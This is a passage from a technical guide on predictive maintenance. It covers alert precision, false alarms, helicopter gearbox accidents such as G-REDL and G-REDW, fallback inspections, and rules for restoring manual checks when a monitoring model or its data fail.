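Whether it is good enough for 9 percent of alerts to be real depends on what staff have to do after each one, since they respond to between 11 and 12 alerts for each real one. If each response is a 15-minute look at a gearbox, staff spend about three hours per real alert, which is well worth it if it prevents a serious failure. If each response requires removing a helicopter's gearbox, no operator could afford it. To meet EASA's suggested target of more than one real alert in five, this fleet would need a false alarm rate below 0.04 percent.

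### Repeated alerts and confirming checks

An operator can wait for a second alert the next day before acting, or check the machine by another method. Here are the results for the same million machine-days, assuming that faults last long enough for a second reading:

| Rule for acting | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Alerts on two days running, if false alarms are unrelated | 90 | 1 | 99% |
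| Alerts on two days running, if half of the false alarms recur | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| An alert, then a check by another method | 86 | 50 | 63% |

The 99 percent figure is too high for most machines. A loose sensor that gives a wrong reading today will probably give another tomorrow, so waiting removes only false alarms with temporary causes.

The confirming check in the last row finds 90 percent of the faults and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false alarms. It might be an oil sample taken after a vibration alert, which works well because a loose vibration sensor doesn't affect the oil. But the check misses some real faults, so the share of faulty days that lead to no action rises from 5 to nearly 15 percent, compared with 10 percent when staff wait for a second alert. There will be more chances to detect a slow fault on later days, but not one that causes a failure within a day.

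Some systems raise an alert only when more than one value exceeds a limit. The vibration monitoring on the Airbus EC 225 helicopter normally requires two out of five consecutive values to exceed the limit, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2014* (2014). If each value from a healthy gearbox had a 1 percent chance of exceeding the limit, and the values were independent, at least two out of five would exceed it only 0.1 percent of the time. If damage raised the chance to 80 percent per value, at least two would exceed it more than 99 percent of the time.

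The rule therefore reduces false alarms with little loss of detection, but it delays alerts. A full set of readings takes 30 to 40 minutes to collect in flight, so five sets take about three hours. This delay hardly matters for wear that develops over weeks.

### Setting the alert limit

An alert limit has to be higher than the readings a healthy machine normally produces. The AAIB points out that if it is only slightly higher, false alarms can create more work than maintenance staff can handle. Manufacturers usually revise their limits as they collect data from the fleet.

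The EC 225 system uses both learned and fixed limits. A learned limit depends on the average and spread of one helicopter's readings, typically over its last 25 flight hours. Suppose the average is 0.08, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 0.11. This limit is sensitive to a sudden change in that helicopter. But if damage raises the readings gradually, the average and the limit rise too, and the readings may never cross it. A fixed limit for the whole fleet prevents this, but it has to be high enough that the noisiest healthy gearbox doesn't trigger an alert.

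For a failure that only costs money, an operator can calculate when a response is worthwhile:

respond if probability of a fault × cost of the failure > cost of responding.

If a response costs $2,000 and a failure costs $500,000, the operator should respond whenever the predicted probability of failure exceeds 0.4 percent. For a failure that threatens lives, the operator first decides the highest probability of missing a failure that it can accept, then sets the alert threshold to meet it. It then needs enough staff to handle the false alarms.

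An airline may also set an earlier alert than the manufacturer's. In the FAA's example, the airline removes a brake with 5 percent of its wear left instead of 2 percent. If a brake lasts 2,000 landings and the aircraft makes six a day, the earlier alert leaves about 17 days to replace it instead of 7. The airline loses 3 percent of the brake's life but gets ten more days and a cheaper repair. Because the earlier alert is an economic limit, the FAA does not necessarily treat a reading beyond it as a fault.

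False alerts were still a problem in October 2026, when Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance firms were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Boeing says it adjusts its alert logic, changes how often alerts appear and tunes them to customers' preferences to reduce clutter. This is sensible for alerts that only help to avoid delays. But if the model has replaced a safety inspection, suppressing alerts can also raise the probability of missing a failure, so a customer's preference is not a good enough reason to suppress them.

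### Parts removed with no fault found

Sometimes the only way to check an alert is to remove the part and send it to a workshop. If the workshop finds nothing wrong, the result is an *unconfirmed removal*, often recorded as "no fault found". If staff removed a part after every alert in the example fleet, about 91 percent of the removed parts would be healthy.

Finding no fault in a removed part doesn't prove that the alert was false. The fault may be intermittent or in a neighbouring part, or the alert may have come before there was much to see. The FAA warns that a technician may see no sign that a system has passed its alert level. A brake with 5 percent of its wear left, for example, is still usable.

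The operator can narrow down the cause of an alert by tracking the serial numbers of replaced parts. If the alert continues after staff replace the part, the cause is probably elsewhere, perhaps in the sensor. If the alert stops but then appears on the next machine to receive the old part, the workshop probably missed a fault in that part.

Procedures for handling alerts work only if workshops report what they find. *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), an AAIB investigation, describes a British trial of anomaly detection on helicopters. Over two trial periods, the researchers could not obtain a single workshop report on gearboxes that operators had removed because of unusual vibration or metal in the oil, so they had little way to tell correct alerts from false ones. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, later committed to adding a process for such reports to its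 guidance by the end of 2012.

Unconfirmed removals can also lead people to abandon a useful warning. In 1986 the manufacturer of the Super Puma helicopter stopped supporting laboratory analysis of gearbox oil, partly because it had led to unjustified removals. The manufacturer accepted that the analysis could detect some failures early, but argued that waiting for the conventional warning signs had never endangered an aircraft. Jarvis and Sleight concluded that oil analysis might have helped identify the deterioration in a Super Puma gearbox that broke up in 2009.

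### G-REDL: a metal flake found a week before the accident

That helicopter, registered as G-REDL, was flying from a North Sea platform to Aberdeen on 1 April 2009 when its main gearbox failed and the rotor came off. All 16 people on board died. A planet gear had cracked from fatigue, as another would at Turøy seven years later. Jarvis and Sleight reconstructed the events of the previous week:

| Date | Evidence | Response |
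|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 667 warnings of metal on the chip detector near the planet gears | None, because the ground computer showed no alert |
| 25 March, first flights | 76 more warnings | Staff saw an alert after the helicopter had left again, and planned to investigate on its return |
| 25 March, later flights | 94 more warnings, then a flake 2.88 millimetres long on the detector | Staff planned to replace the gearbox, then cancelled the replacement |
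| 26 to 31 March | No warnings and no metal | Staff continued extra checks |
| 1 April | A new warning three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure | None, because this detector had no cockpit display |

The helicopter's data card had not closed down properly, possibly because it was full, so nobody saw the 667 warnings. The ground computer still stored them, but it showed no alert and did not print its usual health report. The operator had seen this problem before but had not known its full consequences.

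The engineer who found the metal flake did not think it unusual, because mechanics had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and the same job had left metal particles in the gearboxes of other helicopters.

Staff were also looking at an odd vibration trend, so they telephoned the manufacturer. Its specialist misunderstood which part of the gearbox the metal flake had come from, and the manufacturer assumed that staff had already carried out the checks in the manual. Neither side used the standard written report, which might have exposed the misunderstanding. The vibration trend later turned out to be a false alarm caused by an error in the ground computer, but it had made a real warning about another part harder to deal with. Jarvis and Sleight think that if the flake had been the only finding, the engineers would probably have followed the manual without consulting anyone.

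The engineers then compared the flake with written descriptions without photographs and decided it was silver or cadmium plating, which the manual described as unimportant. The flake had in fact come from the gear that later broke.

Identifying the flake correctly might not have been enough. The manual required 25 flying hours of close monitoring for a piece of steel that small, and staff checked the detectors for 31 hours anyway without finding more. But the manual also required them to open the planet gear section and collect any metal from the magnets inside, which they did not do. If they had found more metal there, they might have replaced the gearbox.

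A later case shows that a clean monitoring period is weak evidence that a gearbox is sound. In March 2011 mechanics found small particles, at least one of them steel, in the gearbox of another Super Puma, G-REDN. They monitored it closely for 25 flying hours, found nothing more and stopped. A scheduled inspection 87 hours after the first discovery found three more particles, of which the electronic monitoring had given no warning. A workshop later found five damaged areas on a planet gear.

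### G-REDW and G-CHCN: less than five hours of warning

In 2012 two EC 225 helicopters, G-REDW and G-CHCN, came down in the sea off Scotland, five months apart. Both stayed upright and everyone survived. In each gearbox, a fatigue crack had grown all the way round a vertical shaft, which broke and stopped driving the oil pumps. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the vibration readings had crossed their alert limits less than five flying hours earlier.

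After G-REDW's last flight on 9 May, its engineers saw an amber alert on the ground computer for the gear on this shaft. An amber alert calls for closer attention, while a red alert requires maintenance before the next flight. The readings had no red limit at the time. The engineers followed the manual's flow chart and checked the sensor. They suspected its fibre washer, replaced the washer and released the helicopter for flight.

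The alert came back after the first flight on 10 May, along with another for the oil pump drives. Following the flow chart, the engineers now checked a chip detector, which was clean. They released the helicopter to fly under close monitoring for 10 hours and sent a report to the manufacturer. The shaft failed later that day, 4.62 flying hours after the first reading above the limit. The operator's vibration specialist had not yet been able to reach the manufacturer by telephone.

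The call would probably not have helped. The manufacturer told investigators that it would have advised completing the 10 hours before deciding whether to look inside the gearbox or replace it. The shaft lasted less than half that long. Both the monitoring system and the manual's response were meant for damage that develops slowly.

The chip detector was also a poor way to confirm this failure. The investigators concluded that the metal in the sump was produced after the oil pumps lost their drive, so the detector had little or nothing to catch while the crack was growing.

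After this accident, G-CHCN's operator began reading the vibration data every time a helicopter returned to base. In July the manufacturer limited this close monitoring to shafts within a range of serial numbers. G-CHCN's shaft was outside the range, so the operator went back to reading its data once a day.

On the morning of 22 October, G-CHCN's readings passed the amber limit and then a new red one. The helicopter landed at Aberdeen with these readings on its data card, but nobody read the card before the next flight. The shaft failed just under 59 minutes into that flight. If someone had read the card, they would have seen a red alert, and mechanics would have had to act on it before the helicopter left.

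The learned limits worked on both helicopters. They were 0.19 for G-REDW and 0.10 for G-CHCN, while the fixed amber limit was 0.6 at the time of the first accident. The manufacturer lowered the fixed limit to 0.3 in July, which was still too high to make either alert come earlier. *New Vertical Shaft Design* (Dettl, 2014), a presentation on the replacement shaft, confirms that the monitoring could detect both failures in advance and lists new limits and in-flight monitoring among the improvements. In-flight monitoring helps most with a fast crack, because the warning can come before the helicopter lands and someone reads the card.

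### Dismissed alerts and misplaced trust

If 9 percent of alerts are real, a technician who dismisses every one will be right 91 percent of the time. Experience will therefore seem to justify dismissing alerts, a habit that eventually leads to a failure. Inspectors also miss a larger share of faults as faults become rarer, but they examine parts instead of responding to alerts, so this is only suggestive evidence of the same danger.

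People can fail to act even after a long series of warnings. Jarvis and Sleight describe the 1980 crash of a Puma helicopter in Brunei, which killed all 12 people on board. Metal had collected on the gearbox's magnetic plug and filter for six weeks, but maintenance staff misread the permitted amount because the manual used an unfamiliar metric term.

Accident reports are a biased sample of dismissed alerts because they cover only the dismissals that preceded accidents. They can't show how often a worn washer really was the cause of an alert. The engineers on G-REDW and G-REDL had plausible explanations for the alerts, and those explanations may have been correct many times before.

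An operator can require staff to test each explanation for an alert. If the washer on the helicopter G-REDW had caused the alert, replacing it should have stopped the alert. When the alert returned on the next flight, the engineers had good reason to suspect the gearbox. A rule could let staff release a machine once on the theory that a sensor is faulty, but require them to keep it out of service after a repeat alert until someone finds the cause.

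Advice to keep operating after an alert should state which reading or new alert would cancel it, because staff learn very little when an alert they expect returns. After a vibration alert on another Super Puma on 12 February 2003, the manufacturer advised the operator to continue flying with close monitoring for 50 flight hours, according to AAIB's *Eurocopter AS332-L2, Super Puma, G-JSAR*. The alert then appeared on most flights, and nine days after the first one, a second vibration measure also crossed its limit.

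People can also put too much trust in a healthy reading. Suppose that a metal flake means a 50 percent chance of a damaged gear, and that a damaged gear has a 60 percent chance of leaving more metal on the detector within 25 hours. If the detector stays clean, the chance of damage is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29 percent.

The clean period is reassuring, but a 29 percent chance of a damaged planet gear is still too high to carry passengers. The clean period is even weaker evidence of a sound gear if the detector catches little of the metal, as at Turøy, and it is no evidence if the data never arrived, as with the blank alert screen on 24 March 2009.

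An operator can test how its staff respond to alerts by occasionally sending a realistic practice alert and recording who reads it, what they check and how long they take. A supervisor who knows about the exercise can stop it before anyone removes a part. Repeating the exercise on a Friday evening would show whether the plant's three-day delay is realistic.

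## Designing fallback checks and rules for restoring inspections

If the model stops receiving data or can't detect a gearbox fault, staff get no warning. An operator that inspects less often therefore needs *fallback checks*, which are inspections or tests it keeps or brings back in case the model or its data fail.

### What a fallback must cover

This table continues the invented example of a gearbox whose faults usually give 600 running hours of warning. A mechanic inspected it every 200 hours before the model entered service and now inspects it every 300.

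| What goes wrong | How staff find out | Fallback check | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stop arriving | An automatic message reports a missing score | Recover the stored readings, or inspect by hand | 80 running hours after the last good reading |
| A sensor fails | It fails a self-test, freezes or disagrees with its neighbours | Measure with a portable sensor, or inspect by hand | 80 running hours after the last good reading |
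| The gearbox runs outside the model's operating domain | Speed, load or temperature leaves the tested range | Inspect every 200 hours, and once more after conditions return to normal | First inspection within 80 running hours |
| The model drifts | Engineers see a drift signal or a missed fault | Inspect the affected gearboxes every 200 hours | Overdue inspections within 80 running hours |
| A failure mode appears that nobody modelled | The model may give no sign of it | Inspect whatever the model's output | Every 300 hours, without waiting for a trigger |

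The 80 hours depend on the fastest faults:

longest gap = shortest warning time − time the model needs to raise an alert − time needed for a repair.

If the fastest known fault gives 150 hours of warning, the model needs 20 hours of data, and a repair takes 50 hours, the longest acceptable gap in sensor readings is 80 hours. The gap has to be counted from the last good reading, because staff may take days to notice that a sensor has frozen.

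The CAA says that if a helicopter's vibration sensor or whole monitoring system fails, the operator should repair or replace it within 25 flying hours. A separate rule applies to parts already under investigation for a worsening trend. Twenty-five hours is short enough for slow wear, but the shaft in the helicopter G-REDW broke less than five flying hours after its vibration first crossed the alert limit, so a permitted outage could miss the whole warning. The 25-hour limit is safe only if something else protects against faults that develop that quickly.

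When aircraft leave the model's operating domain, the cause is often a business decision, such as moving them to a hotter route. IATA warns that a data-driven model represents only its training data, and that a new flight profile or environment may fall outside those data. If planners tell the engineers before the move, the extra inspections can start with the first flight on the new route.

### Lost data and the return to manual tasks

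The FAA expects the manufacturer to consider during certification how long data may be interrupted and what to do about missing information. An airline applying to use the system has to explain how staff will learn that part of it has stopped working, and its training must cover how to respond. A technician may have to go back to the "classic" task, the manual one that monitoring replaced. The FAA's circular sets no limit in hours on interruptions, so the limit has to come from the manufacturer's analysis of each failure mode.

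If a transmission fails but the aircraft has stored the readings, the system may be able to fill the gap later. This completes the record but doesn't restore the lost warning time. If a fault gives 150 hours of warning and the readings arrive 120 hours late, the airline has only 30 hours left for a 50-hour repair.

The procedure also depends on where the failure is. An airline's minimum equipment list states which equipment may be out of order when an aircraft departs, and on what conditions. The list can include the monitoring equipment on board, but not the computers on the ground. The airline needs a separate procedure for failures on the ground, because a failed server could stop monitoring for every aircraft at once.

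Gaps in the data can also distort decisions about the whole fleet. Suppose an airline wants to lengthen an inspection interval using data from 100 aircraft, but ten of them sent no data because dust had damaged their sensors. Those ten probably have the most wear, so leaving them out would make the fleet look healthier than it is. The FAA wants airlines to have a procedure for such gaps, based on how much missing data the manufacturer allows.

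IATA goes further and argues that, for now, monitoring should be "the option" and not "the obligation" for airlines. It also wants aircraft to be able to switch between monitored and traditional maintenance, either briefly during an outage or permanently after a sale to an airline without monitoring. Meissner and colleagues conclude that aircraft must have a fallback, such as the traditional scheduled tasks, that keeps them airworthy without monitoring.

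Switching schedules takes some work, because a gearbox last inspected 250 hours ago is on time under a 300-hour schedule but overdue under a 200-hour one. IATA notes that an aircraft's new operator often has to do a one-time check to bring the aircraft into line with the operator's own programme.

A regulator's approval can also include a fallback. IATA reports that regulators have accepted monitoring in place of fixed intervals for some inspections required by airworthiness directives, such as looking inside an engine's turbine with a borescope. These approvals defined the algorithm, the constraints and the mitigating measures. IATA doesn't specify whether any of the algorithms used machine learning.

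### Combining the model with fewer inspections

In the gearbox example, the model alone misses 5 percent of faults. Three inspections that each find 90 percent of faults together miss 0.1 percent. If the operator uses the model and keeps some inspections, a fault goes undetected only when the model and every inspection miss it. If those misses are independent,

combined miss probability = *m* × (1 − *d*)^*n*,

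where *m* is the model's miss probability, *d* is the chance that one inspection finds the fault, and *n* is the number of inspections in the P-F interval.

With one inspection every 600 hours, the combination misses 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent, of faults. With one every 300 hours, it misses 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05 percent. That is half the original schedule's 0.1 percent, with a third fewer inspections. If a repair takes 50 hours and the last inspection sometimes comes too late, the combination misses about 0.13 percent, still less than the original schedule's 0.33 percent.

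A blind spot that the model and the inspector share largely removes this advantage. Suppose a crack forms inside the gear, where the mechanic can't see it and it doesn't change the vibration. The next table keeps the model's total at 5 percent but varies how many faults neither method can detect:

| Faults that neither can detect | Inspections every 200 hours, no model | Model and inspections every 600 hours | Model and inspections every 300 hours |
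|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| 0.5% | 0.60% | 0.95% | 0.55% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

In the last row, all three schedules miss about the same share of faults. Doubling the number of retained inspections hardly helps, because nearly all the faults still missed are ones that this kind of inspection would not find. The operator would do better to pay for one ultrasonic examination that can detect internal cracks.

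The calculation also assumes that the model can detect the failure mode. If it can't, going from three inspections to two raises the miss probability from 0.1 to 1 percent. If the fault also gives only 150 hours of warning, the miss probability rises from about 33 to 55 percent, because half of these faults would develop and cause a failure between inspections. The operator should therefore base the interval between the remaining inspections on the most dangerous failure modes that the model doesn't cover, even if the combined figure for the others would allow a longer interval.

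### What makes two checks independent

Separate sensors help make two checks independent, because one broken sensor can't disable both. But two vibration sensors may still miss the same crack if it barely changes the vibration. Basing one check on a different physical principle, such as by measuring metal in the oil, gives some protection against this. Even then, the failure of a shared power supply or data recorder can disable both checks.

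An operator can look for parts that two checks share, like the chip detectors at Turøy, by tracing each check back from the decision to the damage and marking whatever appears in both.

A second way of analysing the same signal can still be useful. According to a table from AMS (2021), drift monitoring in nuclear stations can't detect four transmitter failure modes, all of which noise analysis can detect. But both methods would fail if the transmitter's signal were lost.

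People can make two checks dependent too. If mechanics see a healthy score before they open the gearbox, they may search less carefully. If their chance of finding a fault fell from 90 to 70 percent, the combined miss probability with inspections every 300 hours would rise ninefold, from 0.05 to 0.45 percent. The operator can avoid this by withholding the score until the mechanic has recorded a result. It also helps if the engineer who sets the model's alert limit doesn't decide what counts as damage in the inspection.

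Engineers can test whether the model and the mechanics miss faults independently if a third method has confirmed enough faults. Suppose a workshop takes gearboxes apart and confirms 200 faults, and the model had missed 10 of them and the mechanics 20. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about one of the same faults. If both missed the same six, the two checks together miss 3 percent of faults instead of 0.5 percent, and engineers should find out what those six have in common.

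### Random inspection of items the model calls healthy

An operator could inspect a random sample of the gearboxes the model classifies as healthy, instead of inspecting every gearbox less often. Suppose 1 percent of gearboxes are faulty and the model misses 5 percent of those. The share of all gearboxes with a missed fault is then 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. A mechanic who finds every fault would need about 2,000 random inspections, on average, to find one the model missed. A mechanic who finds 90 percent of faults would need about 2,200.

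| Faults the model misses | Random inspections needed to find one, on average | Chance that 300 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 14% |
| 50% | 200 | 78% |
| All of them | 100 | 95% |

Three hundred inspections would therefore probably reveal a model that had stopped working, for instance because a software update broke it, but they would provide very little evidence about whether a good model misses 5 percent of faults or 10 percent. If all 300 gearboxes are sound, the operator can only just rule out that the model is missing every fault.

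Sampling is better at finding a new failure mode that has become fairly common. If 2 percent of gearboxes have a type of corrosion that nobody expected, 150 random inspections have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The mechanics have to look at the whole gearbox, though, because they might miss the corrosion if they follow a checklist based on the failure modes the model covers.

An operator can find more faults with the same number of inspections by deliberately choosing some gearboxes, such as the oldest ones or those with scores just below the alert limit. The operator should still choose some at random, because a gearbox with a fault that the sensors can't detect may have a normal score. Results from the two groups should be recorded separately, since adding the deliberately chosen gearboxes to the random sample would make faults look more common than they are.

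When a sample inspection and the model disagree, the inspection may be wrong. The NRC asked about a few cases in which manual calibration had found transmitters drifting in the unsafe direction, according to AMS's *Online Monitoring Technology to Extend Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2021). The *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* later concluded that the few disagreements had plausible explanations, usually possible errors in the manual calibration. A second person should therefore re-examine a gearbox before engineers record a miss, and also re-examine some of the gearboxes that passed. Otherwise the operator would correct only the inspection errors that count against the model.

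The result also has to get back to the engineers. The CAA's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring* (2018) now includes the process for workshop reports that the regulator promised after the G-REDL accident.

Random inspection tests the model but does little to protect the gearboxes outside the sample. If mechanics inspect 5 percent of the fleet in each 600-hour period, a gearbox with a fault the model missed has about a 5 percent chance of being inspected before it fails. Sampling can supplement the retained inspections of a dangerous item but can't replace them.

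### Backup inspections, second models and physical safeguards

An operator can also back up the model with another model or with something that limits the harm when a part fails:

| Fallback | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backup inspection | Can find damage that nobody predicted | Happens only at intervals and can cause damage itself |
| Second model | Runs continuously at little extra cost | Often has the same sensors and training data as the first |
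| Physical safeguard | Works even if nobody detects the fault | Can fail unnoticed, and doesn't save the part |

Backup inspections can introduce faults, like any other hands-on work. PNNL notes that calibrating a pressure transmitter by hand can damage it with a pressure surge, trap gas in its line or leave a valve in the wrong position. Taking an oil sample without opening the equipment is much less risky.

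A second model is most useful when it relies on different measurements from the first, or when one model is a physics-based calculation that checks a learned model. If two models each miss 5 percent of faults independently, together they miss 0.25 percent. But if engineers trained both on the same few failures, the second might also miss four out of five of the faults that the first one misses. The pair would then miss 4 percent, hardly better than one model. If either model can raise an alert, staff will also have up to twice as many false alarms.

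Physical safeguards don't depend on anyone knowing how the part will fail. If the gearbox drives a cooling-water pump, a standby pump that starts 99 times out of 100 would keep the cooling running in 99 percent of gearbox failures. This includes failures from causes nobody has listed, as long as the same cause doesn't disable both pumps. The standby pump can have hidden failures, so it needs a proof test.

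Some safeguards already exist. Meissner and colleagues cite an example from the FAA's helicopter guidance, a cockpit warning that covers the same failure. The operator must check that the warning comes early enough, because a warning in flight may leave time only for an emergency landing.

For a failure that could kill people, a physical safeguard is usually the best choice. Where one isn't practical, as with most parts of an existing aircraft, keeping an inspection is generally better than adding a second model because an inspection might find something unexpected.

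Operators will want to relax the fallback after a few good years. In 2006 British regulators approved an eight-year backstop for manual calibration of the transmitters at Sizewell B. In 2021 AMS argued that nearly 16 years without any shared drift would justify a longer limit, such as 16 years. The record supports some extension, but the calibrations required by the backstop are also the main way to discover shared drift, so doubling the interval would halve the new evidence. An operator that extends a backstop could do so for half the groups first.

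### Rules for restoring inspections

Once a problem appears, managers have reasons to wait. More inspections cost money, and the next week's data may look better. The operator should therefore write the rules before it reduces inspections. These example rules are for a fleet of 300 gearboxes with about four faults a year:

| Trigger | Action | Deadline | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid reading from a gearbox for 24 running hours | Recover the data or inspect the gearbox | 80 running hours after the last valid reading | Shift supervisor |
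| More than 5% of a gearbox's readings missing in a month | Inspect it every 200 hours | First inspection within 80 running hours | Monitoring engineer |
| Speed, load or temperature outside the tested range | Inspect that gearbox every 200 hours | First inspection within 80 running hours | Monitoring engineer |
| A confirmed fault that the model should have caught | Inspect all gearboxes with the same sensor type and model version | 80 running hours | Maintenance manager |
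| A second such fault within 12 months, or a signal from the drift chart | Inspect the whole fleet every 200 hours | New schedule starts the same day, with overdue inspections done within 80 running hours | Maintenance manager |
| A dangerous failure mode that is missing from the analysis | Inspect the whole fleet for it and repeat the screening | 80 running hours, or sooner if the damage grows faster | Safety manager |

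The second rule covers recurring short gaps. If a loose connector interrupted the data for ten hours every few days, no gap would exceed the 24-hour limit, but the model might never get the 20 hours of continuous data it needs to raise an alert.

How reliably the fifth rule detects drift depends on the number of faults. With four faults a year, a second miss is good evidence of drift. With 20, a model that still catches 95 percent has a 26 percent chance of missing two or more in a year, so the rule would needlessly bring back full inspections about every four years. A larger fleet should use a higher limit on misses or rely on the drift chart.

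Inspections should resume automatically when a trigger occurs, because if the decision needs a meeting, someone can postpone it. The person responsible arranges the inspections but can't cancel them, and a deputy takes over during holidays. If mechanics can't inspect a gearbox before its deadline, the gearbox has to stop. Otherwise, gearboxes would keep running past their deadlines whenever there weren't enough staff to inspect them.

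Naming one person also prevents unclear ownership, a common problem with shared systems. EPRI (2023), the electricity industry's research institute, looked at events involving radiation monitors at nuclear sites and found that ownership of the monitors was not always clear. No single group handled their design, installation, maintenance, calibration and use. A prediction model can easily have the same problem if data scientists are responsible for the software and mechanics for the sensors, but nobody is responsible for making sure the two work together.

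The rules also need conditions for reducing inspections again. One month without faults isn't enough, because a fleet that averages four faults a year has about a 72 percent chance of having none in a given month. Engineers should first find the cause, correct it and test the correction on recorded faults. The operator can then repeat the stages of the original reduction, perhaps more quickly.

Every line in the operator's table of possible problems needs at least one trigger or a permanent inspection. Otherwise the rules will have the same kind of gap as the US railroad waiver, whose triggers cover only track geometry.

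### Keeping the ability to inspect

A rule for restoring inspections works only if the operator has enough mechanics to carry them out. Suppose each of the 300 gearboxes runs 20 hours a day, an inspection takes four hours, and a mechanic has about five hours a day for this work. Inspecting each gearbox every 200 operating hours takes 24 mechanics, and inspecting every 300 hours takes 16. An operator that lets the other eight go will be short of staff if it has to return to the 200-hour schedule.

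Restoring inspections is hardest in the first few days. When the interval drops from 300 to 200 hours, about 100 gearboxes are overdue at once, and another 80 reach 200 hours within the next four days. Inspecting all 180 takes 720 hours of work, but in those four days 16 mechanics can do only 320 hours, and even the original 24 could do only 480. The operator needs an agreement with a contractor, permission for overtime or a plan for which gearboxes to stop first.

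Skills can decline even if the staff remain. EPRI reports that site staff's knowledge of their radiation monitoring systems had declined over time, and that in many of the events, people did not fully understand how emergency plans depended on those systems. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the upkeep of monitors, not inspectors who have stopped inspecting. But inspectors already miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so going a long time without inspecting could plausibly make them miss more.

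If the operator retains some inspections and rotates them among its mechanics, the mechanics keep some of their inspection skill. If the operator relied on the model alone, they would need another form of practice. They could examine scrapped gearboxes with known damage and learn straight away what they had missed. This is safer than opening sound gearboxes for training.

A plant can also lose the ability to inspect its equipment. It may build a new pipe across an inspection cover, throw away a special tool that nobody has used for years, or leave the maintenance instructions out of date when the equipment changes. Once a year, the operator could choose ten gearboxes, act as if the model had failed for them, and record how many its staff inspect within 80 running hours. If they finish only six, the operator should shorten the retained interval or hire more mechanics before the model fails.

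Airlines may have no manual tasks to return to on future aircraft. IATA expects that an aircraft designed from the start for condition-based maintenance could make traditional tasks irrelevant in their present form. That is in tension with its demand that airlines be able to opt out. Leaving out an access panel saves weight, but it also prevents every future owner from inspecting the part by hand. For a part whose failure could bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer should either keep the panel or provide a safeguard that works without the model.
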